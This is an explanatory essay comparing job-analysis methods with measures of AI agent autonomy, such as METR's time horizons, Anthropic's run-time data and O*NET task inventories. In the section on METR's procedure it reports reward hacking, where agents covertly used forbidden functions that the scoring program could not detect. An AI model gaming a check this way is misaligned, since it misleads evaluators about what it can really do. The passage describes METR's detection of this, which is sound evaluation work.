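# Measuring AI agent autonomy with the methods of occupational task analysis

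## Jobs, tasks and what it means for an agent to work alone

Job analysis is the systematic study of what a job consists of and what it demands of the worker. Employers, psychologists and governments have practised it for about a century, mainly to make decisions about hiring, training and pay. More recently, AI evaluators have tried to measure how much work an AI agent can do without help. Many of them rate an agent by the longest task it can usually finish, where a task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. Such a rating rests on assumptions about what counts as one task and how tasks add up to a job, and job analysts have long had to deal with both questions.

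### A job and its parts

The US Department of Labor's 1972 handbook for job analysts includes a sample analysis of the job of an information desk clerk in a department store's credit office. The analyst listed the clerk's seven tasks and recorded the share of working time each one took. Cain (1980) reproduces the whole form in *Procedures Used to Produce the Fourth Edition Dictionary of Occupational Titles*.

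| Task of the information desk clerk | Share of time |
|---|---|
| Answer customers' questions and direct them | 50% |
| Process changes of address that arrive by post | 10% |
| Take reports of lost or stolen charge cards and arrange new ones | 10% |
| Sort and count new credit applications | 10% |
| Order and store supplies | 10% |
| Authorise the cashing of cheques | 5% |
| Return charge cards that customers left behind in the store | 5% |

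(An analyst named Yessarian and an editor named M. Major signed the form, so the clerk may owe something to the novel *Catch-22*.)

A *task* is a distinct piece of work with its own objective. To authorise a cheque, the clerk asks for identification, examines the date, amount, signature and endorsement, initials the cheque and sends the customer to the cashier. Each of those actions is a *step*, which job analysts usually call an "element". The Labor Department defined an element as "the smallest step into which it is practicable to subdivide any work activity". A *duty* is a group of tasks that serve one general goal. The department's form had no level for duties, but the clerk's tasks fall fairly easily into two, serving customers and keeping the office's records and supplies in order. A *job* covers all positions that involve the same work, so a store with three clerks at three information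 desks has three positions and one job.

The boundaries between these levels are less clear than the definitions suggest. CalHR's *Selection Analyst Cohort Job Analysis* (2019), a training manual from California's state personnel department, states that a good analysis of one job usually has 5 to 12 duties and 30 to 100 tasks. Its worked example is a police officer, for whom traffic enforcement is a duty, issuing tickets is a task, and switching on the siren and lights is an element. On that scale, answering customers' questions all morning looks more like a duty than a task. Neither agency is wrong, because the level depends on the purpose of the analysis. CalHR tells analysts to use tasks for a hiring examination and duties for a general description of the job. Anyone who builds a test for AI agents makes the same choice, knowingly or not, and it affects the count of "tasks an agent can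 do".

### Three meanings of autonomy

An AI agent is an AI model together with software that lets it use tools and take many steps toward a goal. The model produces text. The software turns some of that text into actions, such as running a program or opening a web page, and returns the results to the model, which chooses the next step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists memory, a computer interface and web browsers among the usual tools, and mentions agents for research, customer service and software engineering.

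Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, observe that every definition of an AI agent includes autonomy, but that the field has no standard way to measure it. Autonomy is hard to measure partly because people use the word for how long an agent runs, how large a task it takes on and how much authority it has.

*Run time* is how long an agent works before it stops or a person steps in. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, reports run times for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Anthropic timed each turn from when the agent began work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th-percentile turn lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes the previous autumn. This increase was smooth across model releases,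 which suggests that users' habits contributed substantially to it. Anthropic calls run time an imperfect proxy for autonomy. A faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn, and an agent stuck in a loop would have a long run time despite making no progress.

*Size of task* is how large a piece of work the agent can finish. The best-known measure is the time horizon, which the nonprofit evaluator METR reports in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*: the human time of tasks at which an agent should succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. For Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, the 50% figure was nearly five hours. Anthropic set that number beside its own 42 minutes for the longest turns and warned readers not to compare the two. Five hours is what a person would need, on test tasks where nobody interrupts and nothing real is at stake, whereas 42 minutes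 is time on the clock. METR adds that agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. (Newer models have since strained the measure itself, and in May 2026 METR marked its readings above 16 hours as unreliable.)

*Authority* is what the agent may do without asking. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve every action, but users can switch to automatic approval. Anthropic found that new users did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving each step to monitoring the agent and interrupting it, so they could grant it broad authority and still supervise it.

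In practice, an agent can be high on one of these quantities and low on another. An agent that checks every few minutes whether a server is running needs no supervision and very little ability. A much stronger agent has almost no authority if its user insists on approving each command. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat autonomy as a design decision in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. Using the example of a request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI, they hold the model and its tools constant and show how a developer could build the agent at any of five levels, defined by the user's role. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) likewise rates what an agent can do on one scale and what its owner allows on another. The first rating informs the second but does not determine it.

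By that usage, the time horizon measures capability, not autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) objects that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which cannot show how much involvement an agent needs from its user. The objection is fair as a point about the word. But when people ask whether an agent could do somebody's job, they usually have the size of the work in mind, and job analysis is equipped to examine that. From here on, autonomy means how much of a piece of work an agent can finish without a person stepping in.

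### What job analysis is for and where it came from

California uses job analysis mostly for hiring examinations. CalHR explains that writing a sensible test for a special investigator requires knowing what special investigators do. The same information helps employers set pay, judge performance, plan training and teach warehouse workers how to stay safe. Dorsey and Oppler, two psychologists at the Human Resources Research Organization who wrote for the OECD on comparing AI with human workers, explain that a test developer lists the job's tasks, infers the knowledge, skills and abilities they require, and writes questions to measure those. The developer then has to show that the scores relate to the work. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978) made this part of American hiring practice. They asked employers whose selection process favoured some groups over others to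 document its validity, including the job analysis behind it. After the Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the guidelines were unlawful, the US Office of Personnel Management (2026) removed them from its rules for federal hiring but kept the requirement of sound job analysis.

The practice grew out of the factory, where industrial engineers began early in the twentieth century to time the parts of a task and study workers' movements. Lillian Gilbreth defined time study and motion study in her 1914 book, *The Psychology of Management*, and she and her husband Frank filmed people at work to carry out such studies, according to SIOP's *History of Industrial-Organizational Psychology*. During the First World War, the psychologist Walter Dill Scott constructed the system by which the US Army classified and assigned some 3,000,000 men (Lynch, 1968). During the Depression, new public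 employment offices had to match millions of unemployed people with vacancies. A federal research programme that started in 1934 led to the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* of 1939, which briefly defined about 17,500 jobs. Its successor is O\*NET, the Labor Department's online database of occupations, which first appeared in 1998 and now draws much of its information from surveys of workers.

Cain reports that analysts for the *Dictionary* usually watched one or two people at work in each job, interviewed them and checked the account with a supervisor. Employers often steered them toward the best workers. The method was hard to apply when tasks were complex or drawn out, or when a worker did many different things over a long period. For those cases, the handbook offered little beyond existing job descriptions and interviews away from the work site. Evaluators most need guidance on long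 and varied work, which they now hope agents can do, but the older tradition offers the least guidance on it.

### What makes a measurement sound

*Construct validity* is whether a score measures the quality it is said to measure. Suppose the department store gives applicants for the clerk's desk a written quiz on the store directory and treats the result as a measure of skill with customers. The quiz may measure memory well, but it has poor construct validity as a test of skill with customers. AI benchmarks, the standard sets of test items on which developers compare models, can have the same problem. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks. About a fifth required answers in a particular format that can itself be hard for a model to produce, so a low score might reflect trouble with the format rather than the subject. Only 53.4%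 of the articles presenting the benchmarks offered any evidence of construct validity.

A test has *content validity* if its tasks fairly represent the work it is meant to stand for. A test for the clerk that consisted entirely of sorting credit applications would cover a tenth of the clerk's time and omit the half spent on customers, however well the examiner wrote each item. The Uniform Guidelines refer to "important aspects of performance on the job", and they allow an employer to judge importance by the consequences of error as well as by time spent. Authorising cheques takes 5% of the clerk's day, but mistakes in it could cost the store more than mistakes in everything else on the list. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

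*Reliability* is how consistently a worker or an agent succeeds at a task. METR runs each agent six times on every task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated runs reveal this pattern, which an average near 50% does not show. An employer could safely hand over the tasks the agent always completes if there were a way to identify them in advance.

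*Rater agreement* is how far different judges reach the same verdict on the same thing. Bean and colleagues had a second reviewer go over 46 of their articles and obtained an average kappa of 0.524. Kappa is a measure of agreement that discounts luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Zero means that the judges agree no more than they would by guessing, and 1 means that they always agree. On a yes-or-no question, where chance agreement is one half, 0.524 corresponds to the same answer on about 76% of articles. That is only moderate agreement, even though the judges were specialists and could reread the articles at leisure. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the judges were right, because they can share a mistake. Dorsey and Oppler make this point about experts who estimate what AI can do, and say that someone still has to compare the estimates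 with what AI systems do when they attempt the work.

### Eight hours

METR also uses the word "task" differently from occupational analysis, and the difference matters when test results are applied to jobs. METR means a coherent unit of work that nobody can trivially split into independent pieces. By this definition, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. The store clerk spends half of an eight-hour shift on customers' questions, but those four hours are one short task repeated, and the clerk's day contains no eight-hour task. A programmer may spend the same eight hours on a single fault in a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones. The two days would both appear on a timesheet as eight hours, so an agent's ability to do eight-hour tasks does not by itself show whether it could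 do a job with eight-hour days.

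## The case for measuring agents by human task time

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, proposed human time as a yardstick because ordinary benchmarks could not compare models released years apart. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with GPT-2, from 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. On the shortest tasks in METR's collection, which take a programmer a few seconds, GPT-2 succeeded 40% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet every time. On the longer tasks, METR assumed a score of zero for GPT-2 because GPT-3, a far stronger model, had failed them all. A test cannot show how far apart two models are if it is so easy that the newer one gets full marks or so hard that the older one gets nothing.

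Kwa and colleagues used the 50% time horizon to compare old and new models on one scale, similar to a yardstick Richard Ngo had suggested in 2023. GPT-2's time horizon is two seconds, while that of OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, is about 110 minutes, some 3,300 times as long.

### Why hours

Two hours of a programmer's work is easier for most people to picture than a score of 62% on a benchmark they have never seen. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, calls human time the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive. Cotra works at METR, but outside critics also see this advantage. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dispute the shape of METR's curve but agree that the measure's units are interpretable.

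Employers also count labour in hours, so measuring tasks in human time makes it possible to compare an agent's cost with a person's wages, which a percentage score on a benchmark does not allow. The analyst who recorded the information clerk's day gave each task a share of working time, which converts easily into a share of wages. Kwa and colleagues priced a human expert at $143.61 an hour, based on the average salary of a Google engineer at one grade, and found that more than 80% of the agents' successful runs cost less than a tenth of what the person would have cost.

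A percentage also stops at 100, whereas human time has no built-in ceiling. METR's 2025 collection ran from tasks of about one second to tasks of 30 hours, and these five give an idea of the range:

| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
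| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data between two formats, inferring the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a tool for testing share-trading strategies run 30 times faster |

A job analyst would call the first of these a step and the last a task, or possibly a small project. Kwa and colleagues estimate that the shortest work that could stand alone as a commercially useful project takes around an hour. METR places all of this work on one axis. A job analyst would hesitate to do that, but it allows researchers to follow a model from the first steps to the finished project.

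Human time is a useful unit only if it relates to how hard tasks are for agents. Across METR's tasks, the models' average success rate fell as human time rose, and the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in that rate. One plausible reason is that a longer task gives an agent more chances to make mistakes, which it must notice and recover from to finish. In a sample of failed runs that METR's staff read, 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4 came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 for o1, a model about a year newer.

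### From a task to a time horizon

The 170 tasks used in 2025 came from three suites. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with human times from one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven research-engineering problems of eight hours each. METR wrote the other 66, called Software Atomic Actions, to cover tasks that take people as little as a second or so. The writers of these short tasks did not see any model's results while they worked, so they could not tailor the tasks to models' strengths or weaknesses. A program scores every task. METR confirmed that at least one person could complete each task from the instructions, and it keeps most tasks private so that developers do not train models on them.

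METR times people, called baseliners, as they attempt the tasks. For the two longer suites, it hired professionals in the three fields, with about five years' experience on average. On HCAST tasks, it paid them bonuses for success and for beating other baseliners' times. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating. This set-up adds several seconds of overhead, too much for timing a two-second task, so METR's own employees did the shortest tasks in a web application that stopped the clock when they chose an answer. Altogether, METR collected more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours.

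METR counts only successful attempts toward a task's human time. If several people succeed, it takes the geometric mean of their times. For example, if one baseliner needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR prefers the geometric mean because a few people take far longer than the rest, and because it predicted the models' success better. For 21 HCAST tasks, METR had to rely on researchers' estimates. On RE-Bench, everyone gets eight hours, and the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for between seven and nine hours. Only 286 of 558 attempts on the two longer suites succeeded, and Kwa and colleagues accept that ignoring the failures probably makes the long tasks look shorter than they are.

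METR now first tries a new model on a separate set of practice tasks. Staff choose the software that turns the model into an agent and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability, such as a misread tool command. The agent then attempts every task in the main set, about eight times each in the 2025 paper and six in the current procedure. It generally has the same instructions and tools as the baseliners, and it works until it submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or on the amount of text it can process.

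Before counting the successes, METR looks for *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a passing score by exploiting a weakness in the scoring instead of doing the task. In one RE-Bench problem, agents must build a small language model without using certain standard programming functions. Some agents used the forbidden functions indirectly, in ways the scoring program could not detect. METR now uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs. Several human reviewers then decide which runs to score again. They also check that the agent had enough processing budget to finish. The whole exercise usually takes at least one to two weeks.

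**The curve.** Each run now counts as a pass or a fail. Some tasks belong to families of near-variants, such as crosswords of different sizes, and METR gives each member of a large family less weight so that one type of puzzle does not dominate. It then fits a logistic curve, which relates an agent's chance of success to the human time of the task:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the task's human time and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The number b sets how steeply p falls each time t doubles. If t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, which is why h is the 50% horizon. METR knows t from the baseliners and finds the values of h and b that best match the agent's record of passes and failures.

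Take an imaginary agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and b = 0.7. A 30-minute task is two doublings shorter than two hours, so the exponent is −0.7 × 2 = −1.4. Since exp(−1.4) is about 0.25, the predicted chance of success is 1/1.25, or 80%. The same sum for other lengths gives:

| Human time of task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
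| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

This agent's 80% horizon is therefore about 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which corresponds to b between about 0.5 and 0.7. The success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. An agent with a two-hour horizon completes 80% of half-hour tasks and still completes 20% of tasks that would take a person a full working day.

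Test developers have long used curves like this one in item response theory. They usually estimate question difficulty and candidate ability together from the same answers, so a candidate's score can shift when other candidates are added, and the score is in abstract units that need interpreting. METR instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans. Each agent's horizon therefore depends only on its own runs and the human times, and is expressed in minutes. This lets GPT-2 and o3 share a scale even though no single task provides much information about both.

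### Horizons from 2019 to 2026

Kwa and colleagues measured 12 leading models released between 2019 and 2025 and found that their time horizons grew roughly exponentially with release date. The 50% horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days), which is a little more than threefold growth per year. The 80% horizon was much shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

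Kwa and colleagues first fitted this line to nine models from 2023 and 2024, which gave very wide error bars, so they wrote the one-second tasks to extend it backwards. They then checked the trend in two ways. Models released from 2023 onward, measured on the longer tasks alone, had a doubling time of 172 days, which agrees with the six-year figure within the margin of error. The second check used SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of problems from open-source software projects, with human times estimated by other people. Growth was also exponential on this benchmark, but the doubling time was around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the outside estimates were too low for the easiest problems, which would make weak models look weaker and growth look faster.

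In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a revised set of 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, usually because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or an agent could easily game it. Tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated 14 models on the new set, and the doubling times changed as follows:

| Models released | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
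|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row is identical partly because METR did not retest the oldest models and carried over their old figures. Recent growth looks faster on the new tasks because the older models' time horizons fell and the newer models' rose, although the models themselves had not changed. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's from 289 to 320. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and it concedes that it had no rigid rule for selecting them. The doubling time therefore depends to some degree on who picks the tasks, a problem that also arises when employers have to defend the contents of a hiring test.

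Even so, the trend is more reliable than any individual horizon. If every human time in the collection were twice what it should be, every horizon would also be twice as long as it should be, but the slope of the trend line would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to account for failed attempts and uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, whereas a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that grew with task length would be more serious because it would change the slope. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest, so such an error remains possible for the newest models.

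The new tasks did not stay hard for long. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be below 15. In February METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at around 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally, but concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative. The interval is wide because METR needs tasks that the agent fails in order to locate the point of 50% success. If the agent passes nearly everything, horizons of 15 and 50 hours fit its record almost equally well. METR added its warning about readings above 16 hours on 8 May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart.

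METR responded by finding longer tasks, and published its update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR expects to take people far longer than any in the earlier suites. The length of tasks that models could complete kept growing exponentially, although the models did less well where the work called for judgment. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a human working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

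At a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, horizons grow about tenfold in a year. This doubling time falls between the two that Time Horizon 1.1 gave, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The reported figure therefore fits the faster growth of recent years and is not by itself a sign that growth has sped up again.

### What a time horizon is not

METR publishes a list of common misreadings beside its chart, and in January 2026 a lead author on the 2025 paper added a METR note on the measure's limits. The note describes the 50% horizon as the amount of "serial human labor" that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate.

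METR's rule about the thousand one-hour mathematics problems follows from the word "serial." A manager with enough staff could give each problem to a different person and have all the answers in an hour, but anyone who takes over a half-finished repair needs to know what the last person tried.

METR's task times come from baseliners it compares to new hires or freelance contractors, who are skilled but know nothing about the project. An employee who has worked on the same system for years may do equivalent work in much less time, so a two-hour horizon does not cover everything such an employee does in two hours.

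A time horizon also applies only to the kind of work it was measured on, and is incomplete unless that work is named. METR's tasks come almost entirely from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR applied the method to other kinds of work, it found similar exponential trends but horizons of very different lengths. Horizons in mathematics were fairly close to those in software, while those for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models' visual abilities were weak. The January note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

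METR also says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. Most jobs involve other people and have standards of success that no program can score. Even within software, a manager cannot safely hand over every task shorter than the horizon, since some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. Doubling the horizon does not double the amount of automation either. The agent may need help half as often, but its failures will probably be more complicated and take a person longer to fix.

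The figures are also less exact than they look on a chart. METR's original estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 had an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the note's author said they had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. METR reads the 80% horizon off the same two-parameter curve, so it is not a separate measurement. If an agent improves only on very hard tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the agent does no worse on easy tasks.

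METR does not report a 99% horizon. In the worked example above, the formula would put it at about 76 seconds, far from the one- to two-hour tasks on which the agent's results are most mixed. To measure it properly, METR would need around 300 very varied tasks in each band of human time, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would score only 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero.

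At the other end of the scale, it is unclear what a very long horizon would mean. All the tasks in METR's suites at the time of the note were self-contained, whereas most work that takes a person months involves other people. An agent with a three-year horizon might be able to replace someone who gets the usual feedback from a manager on a three-year project, or it might be able to do the whole project with no feedback. According to the note, there is no right answer, because none of the tasks involved back-and-forth with a person.

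## The case for starting from a description of the occupation

METR starts with tasks and measures how long they take people. Job analysts would start by describing an occupation, then choose tasks to represent it, and only then score the agent. In their view, how much of a job an agent can do depends on which tasks the job contains and how much each one counts, so nobody can say without first describing the job.

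Take the department store's information clerk again, and suppose the store has moved its paperwork onto computers. An agent can process changes of address, count credit applications and replace lost charge cards, but it can do nothing else on the clerk's list. It can do three tasks out of seven, or 43%. Those three tasks take 30% of the clerk's time. On a benchmark that contained only paperwork of this kind, the same agent would score 100%. To find its share of the job, an analyst would add up the tasks:

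share of job = w1 × p1 + w2 × p2 + … + wn × pn

Here p is the agent's chance of finishing a task, w is the weight of that task in the job, and the weights add up to 1. A benchmark supplies p only for the tasks its developers chose to include. The weights and the list of tasks for which nobody has measured p have to come from a description of the occupation. These gaps matter more because agents are better at some kinds of work than others, as shown by the large differences in METR's time horizons.

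Dorsey and Oppler turn this argument into a plan in which an evaluator would choose a database of occupations, sample from it, ask experts to judge AI on the sampled work, and check whether detailed and general descriptions lead to the same conclusions. Sampling is unavoidable because a typical professional examination has about 160 questions, so examinations for all of O\*NET's nearly 1,000 occupations would require some 160,000 judgements. Sampling one occupation from each of 16 career clusters would require 2,560. General descriptions leave out more detail of the real work than examination questions do, but they carry over more easily to other occupations, about which examination questions provide little information.

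### How analysts make a task inventory

Analysts start with observation, interviews, manuals and old job descriptions. They write each task as a statement that gives an action, its object, its purpose and the tools or aids the worker uses. One statement for the clerk might be "Compares the signature on a cheque with the customer's identification to decide whether the cashier may cash it." Readers would interpret a vaguer statement, such as "Handles cheques," differently. Analysts who need more detail can split a task into nested goals (hierarchical task analysis) or identify the decisions behind it (cognitive task analysis), but an inventory usually lists only the tasks.

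The analysts send the list to people who do the job, and sometimes to their supervisors. Each person marks the tasks that belong to the job and rates them, typically for frequency, importance and time spent. A task's ratings can differ widely from one scale to another. Barbers give high importance to both cutting hair and sterilising their instruments, but they surely spend far more time cutting hair. A professor may spend hours on email and consider it unimportant.

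O\*NET applies this method to the whole American economy. *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) counts 18,796 tasks across its 1,016 occupations. Workers report whether each task is relevant to their job and how often they do it, in seven categories from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". They also rate its importance from 1 to 5, without being given a definition of "importance". O\*NET labels a task "core" if at least 67% of workers consider it relevant and its average importance is at least 3. It labels the rest "supplemental". The database does not report how long it takes to do a task once.

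O\*NET also describes work in more general terms so that users can compare occupations. Its most detailed tasks belong to single occupations, while about 2,000 "detailed work activities" can apply to several. A higher level contains 41 broad activities, such as "Getting Information", that occur in almost any job.

### Grading work by level

Functional job analysis grades a task by the complexity of what the worker does, whatever its length. The psychologist Sidney Fine developed it at the US Employment Service in the 1950s, on the principle that all work involves information, people and physical objects in differing proportions. The 1977 edition of the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* graded every occupation on three scales:

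| Scale | Functions, from most to least complex |
|---|---|
| Data | Synthesising, coordinating, analysing, compiling, computing, copying, comparing |
| People | Mentoring, negotiating, instructing, supervising, diverting, persuading, speaking or signalling, serving, taking instructions or helping |
| Things | Setting up, precision working, operating or controlling, driving, manipulating, tending, feeding or unloading machines, handling |

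Comparing signatures is at the bottom of Fine's data scale, whether the clerk does it for one minute or all afternoon. Negotiating a settlement with an angry customer is second from the top of the people scale, even if it takes ten minutes. Ranking tasks by how long they take a human could easily put the signatures above the negotiation. Fine also had analysts grade how much a worker's instructions leave the worker to decide, from nothing to both what to do and how to do it. That scale is closer than task length to the everyday idea of working alone.

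However, the levels describe demands on people and may not predict what is hard for a machine. Computing ranks above comparing on the data scale, yet computers did arithmetic well for decades before they could reliably tell whether two photographs showed the same face. The order is also debatable for human workers, since the people scale ranks amusing an audience above persuading a buyer.

### How far raters agree

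All these methods depend on human judgement. *A Meta-Analysis of Job Analysis Reliability* (Dierdorff and Wilson, 2003) combined 299 estimates, from 46 studies, of how consistent these judgements are. It measured agreement between raters as a correlation, which is 1 when two people's ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The average was 0.77 for specific tasks and 0.61 for general activities, such as supervising other people's work. When the same person rated the same tasks twice, usually some weeks apart, the average correlation was 0.68.

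These averages combine small panels with very large ones, which makes comparisons between them misleading. Averaging over more raters cancels out individual quirks, so a large survey gives more consistent results even if each person in it is no better at judging. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the size of this effect:

r(k) = k × r(1) / (1 + (k − 1) × r(1))

Here r(1) is the figure for one rater and r(k) is the figure for the average of k raters. If r(1) is 0.2, five raters give 0.56 and 25 give 0.86. Dierdorff and Wilson used the formula to put all the estimates on an equal footing. For 25 people rating 100 tasks, the results were:

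| What people rated | Estimated correlation |
|---|---|
| Importance | 0.70 |
| Difficulty | 0.66 |
| Frequency | 0.49 |
| Time spent | 0.45 |

Individual studies varied widely around these averages. Still, raters agreed least about frequency and time, and an analyst needs both to work out how much of a job each task takes up. Timing people directly, as METR does, avoids disagreement between raters, though METR had to estimate the times for most of its longest tasks.

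The choice of rater also matters. Five trained analysts reached an adjusted correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.61 for 25 jobholders, but the analysts' figure comes from only ten estimates.

Low agreement can reflect real differences in the work as well as error. Morgeson and Campion (1997), in *Social and Cognitive Sources of Potential Inaccuracy in Job Analysis*, note that people with the same job title often do different work, especially in jobs that let them decide how to do it. Questions about relative time spent tend to reveal these differences. Two clerks who disagree about how long they spend on the post may both be right, in which case no single set of weights fits the job. Morgeson and Campion call the problem of telling real differences from mistakes "intractable".

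Morgeson and Campion also list 16 likely sources of genuine inaccuracy, six social and ten cognitive. In a group meeting, people may go along with the majority. Workers who expect the results to affect their pay have reason to make the job sound demanding. A very long questionnaire can lead to careless answers, and a strong overall impression of a job can affect every rating of it. Morgeson and Campion drew these sources from research on human judgement in other fields and did not measure how much they affect job analysis. They expect little inaccuracy in concrete statements, such as one about changing the fan blades of a jet engine once a week, and more in ratings that require inference. For example, a worker who has never made a particular mistake can only guess at its consequences.

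Some of these faults would make the data look better, as when a panel agrees only because nobody wants to contradict the supervisor.

### When experts rate AI

Judging whether AI can do a task is harder than judging how often a person does it. The OECD's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* describes two trials from 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. In the first, 12 computer scientists rated, from 0% to 100%, their confidence that AI could carry out each of 13 tasks. The tasks came from German and American tests that certify workers in six occupations, including nursing, cosmetology and metalwork.

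The experts' average confidence ranged from 10% to 92% across tasks. At least seven of the 12 experts, a low bar for consensus, gave a clear yes on four tasks and a clear no on five. The other four tasks had no majority either way. The experts also differed in general optimism. Across all the tasks, one averaged 30% confidence and another 73%.

The task descriptions caused part of the trouble. One task was to build a three-dimensional computer model of a part, but the description did not specify whether the part was a cup or a car. Some experts searched the internet for an explanation of the work. Most tasks with short descriptions got higher ratings than those with long ones. Experts were on average 35% confident that AI could do a manicure, which had a short description, and 19% confident about a chemical hair wave, which had a detailed one. The manicure may be easier for AI, or its description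 may have left out the hard parts. The experts also had different kinds of AI in mind. Some assumed a general-purpose system, and others assumed an expensive machine built for that one task.

The OECD tried to fix this by asking about underlying capabilities. In the second trial, experts compared AI with what nine of the tasks require of humans. They used some of 18 categories, such as "logical reasoning" and "fine motor skills", each with three levels. They found the categories vague and the scale confusing, and many answered "Don't know". The results matched those of the first trial for some tasks but not others. The experts found it useful to see each task broken into steps, but several said that an analysis meant for human workers was not detailed enough for judging a machine. They also noted that an employer might redesign the work around AI, which a description of the current job would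 not show.

The OECD has since built an exposure measure that compares AI with the requirements of occupations in nine cognitive, social and physical domains. AI comes closest to meeting the requirements of routine information processing and administrative work, and is furthest from meeting those of work that depends on contextual judgement, interpersonal understanding and responsibility. The OECD finalised the AI ratings for the trial version of the underlying indicators in November 2024. Such ratings go out of date quickly, whereas descriptions of occupations stay useful for years.

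### Mapping benchmarks onto occupations

A description of occupations can also be used to check what existing tests cover, without judging what AI can do. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, did this for 43 agent benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks. They built two maps from O\*NET. One divides work by domain, from 23 job families down to occupations and their tasks. The other divides it by activity, from four broad headings (information input, mental processes, interacting with others and work output) down to the 41 general activities, which Wang and colleagues call skills.

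Many benchmarks contain hundreds of near-identical tasks, so Wang and colleagues drew from the larger ones in batches of five until new batches added almost no new kinds of work. This left 10,288 tasks. A language model, GPT-5, assigned each task to every place where it belonged on the two maps. It placed 91.2% of the tasks on the domain map and 95.5% on the activity map. People who checked samples of the results agreed with the model about nine times in ten. Most disagreements involved ambiguous tasks, such as building a music recommendation system, which could count as media work or as computing.

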